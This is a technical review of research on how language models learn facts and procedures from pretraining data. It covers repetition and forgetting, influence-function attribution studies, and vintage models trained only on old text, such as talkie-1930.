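A model would thus lose as much of its gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Paraphrased passages usually had a smaller a than exact copies, so the model tended to forget their facts more slowly. Exact copies produced larger initial gains, but the two ended up at a similar level after 2,000 steps.

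If the fitted line eventually reaches zero, a fact that appears too rarely will be completely forgotten between appearances, and more training won't help if the fact keeps appearing at the same rate. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending the fitted lines, and caution that the real threshold probably varies, for instance with the number of related facts in the data. Larger models gained more from each encounter with a fact, but models later in pretraining gained no more than earlier ones. This suggests that longer training helps mainly by repeating more facts often enough for the model to retain them.

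This would explain an older finding about rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on them. Letting a model look up documents reduced its dependence on what it had seen in pretraining.

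Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a commercial model by asking GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science papers without letting it search. Of the references, 15 were completely correct, 68 had wrong details and 17 matched no known paper. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, and references became nearly word-perfect above about 1,200 citations. The model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers. The sample is small, and citations are only a proxy for how often a paper appears in the training data, which outsiders can't inspect.

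Counting appearances is difficult even with open data. A search for "Buffalo Bills", an American football team, misses sentences that say only "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also returns pages about the city. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on the labelled text. The models correctly answered 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions. OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about a thousand times as much text, scored 74% and 13.9%. The extra text raised both scores but didn't narrow the gap between them.

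The LMEnt models also forgot frequent facts more than rare ones during training, presumably because they had learned more of them. They learned facts better when the text named things explicitly. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same with their invented people, whose details were easier to retrieve when every sentence used the full name instead of "she" or "he".

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, inserted 28,108 facts from Wikidata into web text as template sentences, between 10 and 10,000 times each. Recall improved with repetition up to a point and then collapsed, eventually falling below that of models that hadn't seen the sentences. In larger models, recall collapsed after fewer repetitions. It is unclear how this fits with the experiments on invented biographies, where 1,000 passes over a fixed text did no such damage.

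### Explanations and paraphrases

A birth date is a simple fact that can be stated in a limited number of ways, whereas professional knowledge more often comes with reasons, exceptions and worked cases. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (September 2026), Lee, Huang and colleagues tested material closer to professional knowledge. They took 12 computer science papers, 12 opinions from US federal appeals courts and 12 medical case reports, all published too late to be in the pretraining data of the OLMo-2 models. They had a language model write paraphrases of each document, along with what they call auxiliary views, which explain the content as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a page of questions and answers.

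The researchers then continued training the models on different combinations, keeping the total number of tokens about each document the same. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model under conditions close to its original pretraining:

| Training text | Multiple-choice questions on stated facts | Multiple-choice questions needing inference |
|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | 41.3% |
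| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The explanations helped even with facts that the original documents stated outright. Lee and colleagues checked whether the explanations had repeated the tested phrases and so given away the answers, and found that they contained those phrases less often than the originals did. However, the model trained only on explanations assigned a lower probability to the original wording than the model trained on the documents themselves did, so it could be a worse choice for a lawyer who needs the exact words of a ruling. Even the best of these models got more than half of the factual questions wrong.

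Paraphrases greatly improved the results for Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies but barely helped in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing helps less as the batch (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights) grows, and they suggest that this explains the conflict. The difference in tests may also have contributed, because Allen-Zhu and Li required a model to find a detail from a name alone, while Chang and colleagues let it complete a sentence.

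### Facts whose probability changes from year to year

In October 2026, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, tried to study the learning of different kinds of facts without counting mentions at all. They used eight models of identical design, each trained on web pages collected in a single year from 2017 to 2024. For every question in six multiple-choice tests, they measured how improbable each yearly model found the question together with its correct answer. This is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same quantity as the pretraining loss, averaged here over the tokens. The temporal variability score of an item i is the standard deviation of the eight values divided by their mean:

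TVS(i) = std(NLL₂₀₁₇(i), …, NLL₂₀₂₄(i)) ÷ mean(NLL₂₀₁₇(i), …, NLL₂₀₂₄(i))

They then tracked six other models through pretraining. Early on, these models did about equally well on high-variability and low-variability items. By the end, they did better on the high-variability items in 34 of 36 combinations of model and test, by an average of 7.3 points. On this scale, guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100, so on a test with four options, 7.3 points would be about 5.5 percentage points of accuracy.

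Much of this advantage comes from how easy the items are. Suppose two items both have a standard deviation of 0.1, but one has a mean of 2 and the other a mean of 4. The first, which is more predictable, scores twice as high. When Su and colleagues adjusted for the mean, the gap fell to 3.7 points. When they also adjusted for how well the yearly models could tell the right answer from the wrong ones, it fell to 1.4 points and was positive in only 22 of the 36 combinations. Adjusting for the mean alone left a gap of 6.9 points on science and academic questions, but only 0.5 on common-sense questions.

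Su and colleagues stress that the score doesn't measure how common a fact is. A rule that appears equally often in every year's web pages should get a low score, and so should a rule missing from all eight years, because all eight models would find it about equally improbable. A high score for an accounting rule might mean that people had started writing about it more, but it wouldn't show how many pages mentioned it.

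### Common rules and obscure manuals

None of these experiments tested the rules of an occupation, so applying their results to such rules is inference. The rule that whoever orders goods shouldn't also approve the payment is about as favourable a case as there could be. It appears in textbooks, auditors' guides, exam questions and news reports of frauds that happened when a company ignored it. A model should be able to retrieve such a rule from almost any question about it.

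Suppose one port's handling manual, available online as a single PDF, gives customers three days to claim for a short delivery. A model would probably train on that sentence only once or a few times, with long gaps in between, and anything it learned would probably fade. The celebrity effect may not prevent this, because the model in that experiment trained many times on each obscure person's single biography. Similar rules from other ports could also lead the model to give a more common deadline with no sign of doubt. A company that depends on the three-day rule would do better to give the model the manual directly than to rely on pretraining.

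It is harder to predict how well a model will learn standard contract clauses. Thousands of contracts may contain the same clause word for word, so a model might reproduce it perfectly and still fail to answer questions about what it requires, as happened with the single biographies. Removing duplicates before training would also eliminate many of the copies. But lawyers write plenty of commentary on common clauses, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that models learn the content better from such commentary than from more copies of the clause.

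The order in which a text presents a rule could also matter. Manuals tend to name a procedure and then describe when it applies, but a clerk whose invoice lists 400 boxes when the warehouse has only 350 starts from the situation and needs the procedure. If the difficulty with reversed facts extends to rules, a model trained only on the manual might explain a short-delivery claim when asked about one, but fail to suggest it when given the invoice and the warehouse count. Forum threads and case studies usually begin with the problem, so they may be more useful for training than their share of the corpus suggests. Researchers could test this with an open corpus by counting how often each rule appears, in how many wordings and in which order, and then asking the model both to explain the procedure and to choose it for a given situation.

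## How procedures are learned: tracing answers to training documents

A model must have stored a birth date to state it, but it can multiply two numbers using a general method, even if no training document contains that calculation. To find out where such methods come from, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had affected two models' answers to simple maths questions. They concluded that the models had learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them, rather than retrieving stored answers. This is an early result, and it has since drawn some serious criticism.

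### What an influence function estimates

Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive for millions of documents. An influence function instead estimates how the answer would change if one document counted slightly more. Suppose that training minimises the average loss L over N documents, and that document x gets a small extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ)

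Calculus gives the rate at which the model's weights θ shift as ε rises from zero, and therefore the rate at which any quantity f that depends on them changes:

I_f(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

- ∇L(x) is the gradient of the document's loss. For each weight, it gives how fast that loss would rise if the weight rose.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the total training loss in each weight changes as every other weight changes. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's push into an actual shift. The shift is large where the total loss is nearly flat, and small where the other documents hold the weights in place.
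- f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and ∇f(θ) gives its sensitivity to each weight. The ᵀ turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a model has only one weight, and that ∇L(x) is −2, H is 4 and ∇f is 3. The weight shifts by 2/4 = 0.5 per unit of ε, and the influence is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the document makes the answer more likely. If H were 40, the influence would be only 0.15.

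The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) introduced a way to approximate the calculation for models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. The approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller tables. It also leaves out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Even so, Ruis and colleagues had to estimate about 70 billion numbers for their smaller model and 320 billion for the larger one.

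The researchers checked the approximation by retraining. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, they removed the 2,000 that EK-FAC ranked as most influential and repeated the fine-tuning. The new model got 38% of the test questions right, against 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. So the scores identify examples that matter, at least in fine-tuning. Removing the examples ranked highest by a method that ignores the Hessian and needs less compute lowered accuracy nearly as much, to 43%. Repeating the check on pretraining data would have taken far too much compute.

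### Five million documents and 80 questions

The two models have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, belong to Cohere's Command R family, and were trained on the same data. Ranking all of that data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. Ruis and colleagues therefore sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, spread evenly over the training run, and processed all the questions in one pass. The sample holds about 2.5 billion tokens, which would be 0.04% of the 5.9 trillion that the smaller Olmo 3 first trained on.

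Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the 7B model, the reasoning questions were 20 two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 that asked for the slope of a line through two points. The 35B model got the same slope questions and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time. They also wrote 20 control questions for each model, which resemble the others but contain their own answers. One states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for its slope.

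### The height of Everest and the slope of a line

One factual question was about the world's tallest mountain and its height. For the 7B model, the most influential of the 5 million documents is a list of trivia questions, and the fifth item gives Everest's height as 8,848 metres, or 29,029 feet. Documents with the answer also rank fourth, sixth and seventh. The trivia list is in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions, including one about the largest ocean, which is also on the list. The model's answer was 8,849 metres, or 29,029 feet. Those figures don't quite match because 8,849 comes from a newer survey, so the model probably combined numbers from different documents.

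One of the slope questions gave the points (93, 28) and (74, 47). The calculation is:

(47 − 28) ÷ (74 − 93) = 19 ÷ (−19) = −1

The 7B model calculated both differences, divided them and gave the right slope, despite a garbled step about reversing the direction of the line. A document could supply this answer directly only if it contained the same subtractions. The influential documents for slope questions tend to show the method with other numbers, or with none. One is a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), and another is an exam question about the formula. Documents that set out the calculation in code or maths were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model, and for all 20 with the 35B model. Such documents appeared 51 times in the 35B model's rankings, but there were only eight different ones.

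The researchers found the answer among the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found an answer twice with the 7B model and never with the 35B model. In both cases, the steps were spread over separate documents. Individual documents also usually influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

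The contrast would mean little if the sample contained no answers to the reasoning questions, but it did contain some for the sums. A partial search found the result of at least one step for 13 of the 20 sums in documents outside the top 500. For instance, a post about a number puzzle contains 4 + 5 = 9, but it ranks 2,140th for the question (5 + 4) × 2. For the slopes and linear equations, the search found only three such steps, so the lack of answers in the top 500 is unsurprising.

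The sample for the 35B model is too small to support much of a conclusion. Its top 1,000 documents included 15 of the 17 found to contain the answer to a factual question and four of the seven found to contain a reasoning step. The difference was clearer with the 7B model, whose top 1,000 included 35 of 73 documents for facts and 9 of 43 for reasoning steps.

### Shared procedure or shared layout

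If a document teaches a method, it should help with every question that calls for the method. Ruis and colleagues therefore took pairs of questions and measured how closely the influence scores of 5 million documents on one question correlated with their scores on the other. With the 7B model, the correlation averaged 0.32 for pairs of slope questions and 0.06 for pairs of factual questions.

Shared wording could also explain such a correlation. The question and its answer enter the formula only through ∇f. Two answers that share most of their words will tend to have similar gradients, and therefore similar rankings, regardless of what the model has learned about slopes. Answers to slope questions often differ only in their numbers. One such pair, from the 35B model, had a correlation of 0.89. In a pair from the 7B model, both slopes were −22 but the line breaks differed, and the correlation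 was 0.55.

The control questions give some idea of how much superficial similarity can explain. For each type of question, Ruis and colleagues found its highest correlation with a question of an unrelated kind, and then counted how many pairs within the type exceeded it:

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above the highest unrelated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
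| Two-step sums | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Factual | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Factual | 35B | 0 of 780 |

Ruis and colleagues concede that superficial features explain most of the correlation between linear equations. The evidence for a shared procedure therefore comes mainly from slopes, with weaker support from sums. Even for slopes, the controls can't fully reproduce the effect of a shared layout, because their answers are usually much shorter than a worked slope calculation.

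### What code contributes

Code was heavily over-represented among the influential documents for reasoning. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that the researchers count as a source of code, supplied 50 times its expected share of the top 50 documents with the 7B model and 62 times with the 35B model. Further down the rankings, other code appeared at about twice its expected share. For factual questions, Wikipedia supplied five to six times its expected share of the top 50.

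Code was over-represented among the documents that made the answers more likely, but it was almost as over-represented among those that made them less likely. It was also over-represented for the control questions, which needed no reasoning. The rankings show that code has large effects on answers of this kind, but not that the effects come from the procedures in it or that models learn to reason from code.

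Some of the benefit may come from code's regular structure. Researchers have tested this with sequences that a simple algorithm generates, without any explanation. They also call this "procedural data", but they mean something different from Ruis and colleagues. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of these sequences improve particular algorithmic skills in small models. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), training on such data also raised scores on tests of common sense. Sorting numbers can't have taught those models anything about everyday life, so the structure must have helped.

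Experiments that vary the amount of code in pretraining are better evidence than rankings. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) cites two from 2024, by Aryabumi and colleagues and by Petty and colleagues, in which training on code improved reasoning in ordinary language. Other evidence suggests that models store programming methods in a form that isn't tied to particular wording. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on invented algorithms in Python alone could use them in other programming languages. This supports the view that models learn procedures, without relying on influence functions.

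### How far to trust the scores

Ruis and colleagues noticed irrelevant documents in the 35B model's rankings more often than in the smaller model's. For one slope question, the 35B model's top-ranked document describes a lunar eclipse in 1946, as seen from an island in Kiribati. It is unclear whether such documents are noise or had some real effect. The two models' scores were also almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 on the 36 questions that both answered, although the models had trained on the same data. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models draw on different documents, but errors in the approximation could produce the same result.

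Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions where the right answer was known. They fine-tuned two models on mostly harmless examples, with about 8% harmful ones, and then looked for the training examples behind the harmful replies. Three influence methods ranked a harmful example first in at most 21% of cases, while a simple comparison of the models' internal activity did so in at least 96%. On arithmetic problems, the same influence methods picked an example of the right type at least 94% of the time. Li and colleagues studied fine-tuning and didn't use EK-FAC, so their results don't directly refute Ruis and colleagues. But they suggest that maths is an unusually favourable subject, and that the method could do much worse on, say, legal questions.

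*Under the Influence* (2026) objects that studies of pretraining, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, never explicitly verified that high-scoring documents have the properties that matter for the model's behaviour. This seems partly unfair, since Ruis and colleagues read many of the top documents and had a larger model label the top 500 for every reasoning question. But a document that contains the slope formula can score highly for another reason, such as its layout, and reading the document won't show which feature was responsible.

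Changing the training data would be a stronger test, and the results so far are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly predicted the effect of removing or reweighting data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. They found that whole documents were too coarse a unit to target. Dropping the 10% of pretraining documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Suppressing selected tokens during pretraining, after correcting the scores for words that also occur in harmless text, reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), however, reports interventions on training data that confirmed the effect of specific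 documents on how small circuits form inside a network.

Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could concentrate on text that demonstrates procedures, since pretraining need not cover every case, but their experiment can't establish this. As Matlin and colleagues point out, a document that helped a model may add little once the model has learned from it, and one that contributed nothing early on may become useful later.

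There seems to be no replication of the pretraining experiment. The closest follow-up is *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* by Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), who applied EK-FAC to fine-tuning data. They found that maths and code examples each influenced answers in the other subject, although examples from the same subject had the most influence. They then used the influence scores to change the data, replacing easy maths problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 20%, which is only about three more of the competition's 30 problems. The score on LiveCodeBench rose from 33.8% to 35.3%.

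### Learning a procedure from its description

The slope documents include both formulas and worked examples, so the rankings don't show whether a description alone would have been enough. Cook and colleagues, including Ruis, tested this with fine-tuning. They generated short Python functions that combine loops, conditions and arithmetic, and gave them made-up names. They trained a model on the source code of some of these functions, then asked it what each one returned for a given input, without showing it the code again.

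The models learned almost nothing from the source code alone. They became able to run the new functions only if they also trained on 100 other functions together with worked examples of those functions. The examples could come in a training stage before or after the new source code. When they came first, Qwen3-14B gave the right result 37% of the time, and training on one function's source code was as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples of it. As with the invented biographies, the researchers had to vary the wording around each function. Models also learned better from code than from equivalent descriptions in English, though the difference was smaller for larger models. They were still more reliable when the code was in the prompt.

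In another of these experiments, Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. Examples on the web heavily favour certain shifts, such as 13 places, so the researchers skewed some of their training examples in the same way. A model trained only on the skewed examples did worse on the rarer shifts. A model trained on the cipher's code handled different shifts more evenly, and one trained on both did best. Forum threads about invoices probably have a similar bias towards common problems, and a manual could correct this as the code did.

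Both kinds of text exist for most office procedures, and pretraining mixes them together. It is an open question whether that mixture works as well as Cook and colleagues' two stages. Most of their test functions were also short and exact, while manuals tend to leave out steps their readers already know.

### From slopes to invoices

No attribution study of planning, tool use, law, medicine or business seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest is a study of social reasoning, also led by Matlin. The researchers used unlearning (training a model to lose what it learned from selected data) and found that performance on social and technical tests depends on different kinds of text. They warn that unlearning is an imperfect substitute for retraining, because the suppressed behaviour can return.

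Comparing an order, a delivery record and a bill is like calculating a slope in that the same steps apply whatever the quantities are. If the slope result carries over, a bookkeeping guide that works through a delivery of 90 chairs should help a model handle a delivery of 350 boxes. But companies handle short deliveries differently, whereas every textbook gives the same formula for a slope, so a model could blend the companies' rules into a procedure that none of them uses. The test questions also named the procedure, so they didn't test whether a model can work out which procedure a situation calls for, as the clerk must.

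An agent would also have to open the delivery record and put the payment on hold. Tool use has at least been tested by changing the training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model first trained on difficult reasoning problems without any examples of tool use. After both had the same initial agent training, it did substantially worse than a Qwen model on most agent tests. Adding examples of tool use to pretraining closed much of the gap. Some of those examples were ordinary multi-step text converted into sequences of tool calls, which suggests that the model had not learned to act from the prose alone.

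## What changes when the training text stops in 1930

Training a model on different text is a stronger test than tracing its answers to documents. Removing one subject, such as invoices, from a web corpus is hard because mentions of it are scattered throughout. It is easier to leave out everything published after a certain year, at least with library collections that record the year. Researchers call a model trained this way a vintage model. The largest vintage model with a matched modern counterpart is talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented in *Introducing talkie* (2026).

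### Two networks of the same design

The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The cutoff was chosen because works published through 1930 are now in the public domain in the United States.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a corpus of filtered web pages. It has the same architecture as the 1930 model and was trained with the same amount of computation, which for networks of equal size implies about the same number of tokens. Most comparisons between language models mix differences in size, design, training and text. A difference between the twins' scores has to come from the text or from chance, so comparing them is close to an experiment on the content of pretraining.

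The two models performed similarly on tests of core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Some of the knowledge questions concerned things that didn't exist in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The similar scores on language and numeracy suggest that a model doesn't need anything specific to the modern web to learn to read a sentence about a short delivery or subtract 350 from 400.

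Programming was a harsher test, since Python dates from 1991 and talkie can hardly have memorised any. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of vintage and modern models of increasing size. They put some Python functions in the prompt as examples, asked for new functions from HumanEval, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small modification of an example.

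In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest this reflects some understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model allowed 100 attempts could also find a one-character change by luck.

### Scanning errors and unfamiliar prose

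The twins' training texts differ in quality as well as date. Nothing in talkie's corpus began as a digital file, so software had to transcribe it from scans, sometimes very badly. In one transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became the "Emerald Cit4".

Levine and colleagues measured the harm from transcription errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. Ordinary machine transcription gave 30% of the learning efficiency of human transcription, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. If 70% efficiency is like having 70% as much text, 260 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 180 billion clean ones. The twin did not have this problem. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors, but they are built on modern models and sometimes insert modern facts into text that is supposed to stop in 1930.

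The mix of subjects differs too. Talkie might fail a science question because old newspapers and court rulings contain little of the relevant science, even if people had known the answer for a century. Levine and colleagues suspect that transcription errors and the subject mix both contribute to talkie's weaker results, but they haven't separated the two effects.

The wording of the tests may also favour the twin. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) studied this with the common-sense test HellaSwag in *A Language Model from 1913*. They kept only the questions on old subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life, then had Claude rewrite 2,048 of them in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff.

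| Model | Original HellaSwag (%) | Old subjects only (%) | Rewritten in older prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Changing the prose cut Qwen's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than two, while changing the subjects made little difference. Clumsy rewriting could explain part of Qwen's drop, but not TypewriterLM's gain. The filter that halved the knowledge gap between the twins removed modern subjects but not modern phrasing, so some of the remaining gap may come from phrasing rather than knowledge.

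Post-training introduces modern influences, but only into the chat version of talkie. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on material from old reference books. They then trained it on its own answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and fine-tuned it again on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this process, an earlier, 7-billion-parameter talkie answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

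Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM's answers. They required every word in a training answer to occur in a source passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Comparing base models, before they are trained on such answers, is still the best test of what old text teaches.

### Measuring a cutoff in bits per byte

A cutoff is only as good as the dates on the documents, so researchers also check it from the model's side. The usual measure is how improbable the model finds a piece of text:

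bits per byte = NLL ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The NLL here is the total for the whole passage. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte. Counting bytes instead of tokens makes it possible to compare models that divide text into tokens differently.

Luo and colleagues tested the talkie base model on descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. The model averaged 1.138 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.605 for events after it. At those rates, a 100-byte description would take about 114 bits to encode for an earlier event and 161 for a later one. Each extra bit halves the probability the model assigns, so the additional 47 bits make the later description about 100 trillion times less probable.

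Descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict, perhaps because they contain more unusual names, so these figures alone don't prove that the cutoff caused the rise. Luo and colleagues therefore scored the same descriptions with Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on modern text. Its score stayed fairly flat from decade to decade and fell slightly towards the present, so the later events aren't generally harder to predict.

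*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese, also called Lüshi-1840, with 983 million parameters and an intended cutoff of 1840. Liu tested it on a year-by-year history compiled in the 1910s and 1920s, and divided the model's bits per character by those of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. A higher ratio means that Lüshi-1840 predicted the text less well relative to Qwen. The ratio was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, which is 1.38 times as high. When Liu replaced Lüshi-1840 with each of four other modern models, the later ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01 times the earlier one.

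However, the rise began before 1840. The court chronicles that supplied much of the later training text end in 1820, and the measure follows what the sources cover rather than the date in the model's name. Liu showed this with smaller models that differed only in their training text. Adding later court records reduced the rise from 1.33 to 1.16, and the scores began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records begin. This is strong, direct evidence that how well a model handles a period depends on whether it was trained on records of that period.

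Polish models show the same pattern for individual words. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models on text from 1800 to 1918 and tested them on matched sentences containing older or newer words. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the newer words, a gap that modern Polish models didn't show.

Averages like these can't rule out small leaks. Liu knew that the corpus contained at least four whole books from after 1840, and none of the tests on the model revealed them. Direct questions are better at finding leaks. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation, and the released model has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

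Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 events. They counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and at least one true detail that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Correct on events before its cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, chat version | 13 billion | English to 1930 | 34.5% |
| talkie-1930, base model | 13 billion | English to 1930 | 2.9% |
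| TypewriterLM, best version | 7.24 billion | English, 1700–1913 | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | English to 1900 | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | Victorian British texts | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | London texts, 1800–1875 | 0% |

The two versions of talkie share the same pretraining, so most of the jump from 2.9% to 34.5% probably comes from eliciting knowledge the model already had, although the conversations with Claude could have supplied a few facts. The chat version gave some correct information for about nine (0.9%) of 1,025 events after the cutoff, which is too few to explain how well it does on earlier events.

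An early version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this leak to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The catalogue dated the whole series by its first year, 1789, so the modern volumes got into the training text. Long-running official series are a natural source of institutional knowledge, but they are unusually easy to misdate.

Another project, Ranke-4B, might allow finer comparisons because its models have different cutoffs, ranging from 1913 to 1946. A team of economic historians trained the 4-billion-parameter models on 80 billion tokens. Comparing them could show what the text of particular years adds. Finance researchers also train yearly models, to keep later news out of their forecasts.

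### Questions from before 1931

Modern tests put talkie at a disadvantage, so a fair comparison also needs questions based on texts from its own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides 866 of them, based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. The sources include diaries, newspapers, textbooks and trial records, and each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. In one version of the test, researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the real answer and to several wrong ones, and count the most probable as its choice, without having it write an answer.

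| Model | Filling gaps in period text (%) | Period passages and dialogue (%) | Knowledge and inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

The twin, which had led talkie on knowledge, now trails it by 10 points. Underwood and colleagues caution that style strongly affects results on the longer answers, since a modern model may assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to the real one. But fine-tuning Qwen on period text more than quadrupled its score on filling gaps while its knowledge score fell slightly, so talkie's lead on knowledge probably reflects more than a familiar style. The lead isn't large in absolute terms, though. It amounts to about 23 questions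 at most, because the category has no more than 234.

The results were very different when the models had to write their own answers. The chat version of talkie got 22.6% on knowledge questions, against 50.2% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and 96.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The twin wasn't part of this comparison, so the gaps reflect differences in size, post-training and written reasoning as well as training text. They do show that a powerful modern model can answer questions about 1897 far better than a small one trained only on old text, which makes the modern model the better choice for someone who only wants to know how a Victorian counting house worked.

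Vintage models also blur the periods within their training text. In style, the chat version's answers seemed on average 12.6 years later than the date requested, and the base model's 30.2 years later. Underwood and colleagues point out that training on a corpus that ends in 1930 isn't enough by itself for a model to learn how 1850 differed from 1920. If asked about the law on short deliveries, talkie could well combine rules that never applied at the same time.

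### Fine-tuning both twins to repair software

The HumanEval result shows how little programming talkie could pick up from a few examples in a prompt. Ricardo Olmedo, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gave it many more examples by fine-tuning the base model on 100,000 trajectories from SWE-smith, a collection of software-engineering tasks. Each trajectory records, step by step, a coding agent's commands, their output and the agent's changes to the code. Olmedo published the result on Hugging Face, where the *talkie-1930-coder* page reports a score of 4.48% on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These tasks are real problems in open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its change passes the project's tests.

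The score is an average of five runs, which solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 tasks. Solving 20 such problems is remarkable for a model pretrained on text from before electronic computers. But measuring how much the old text contributed requires a control, because the 100,000 trajectories are full of modern code.

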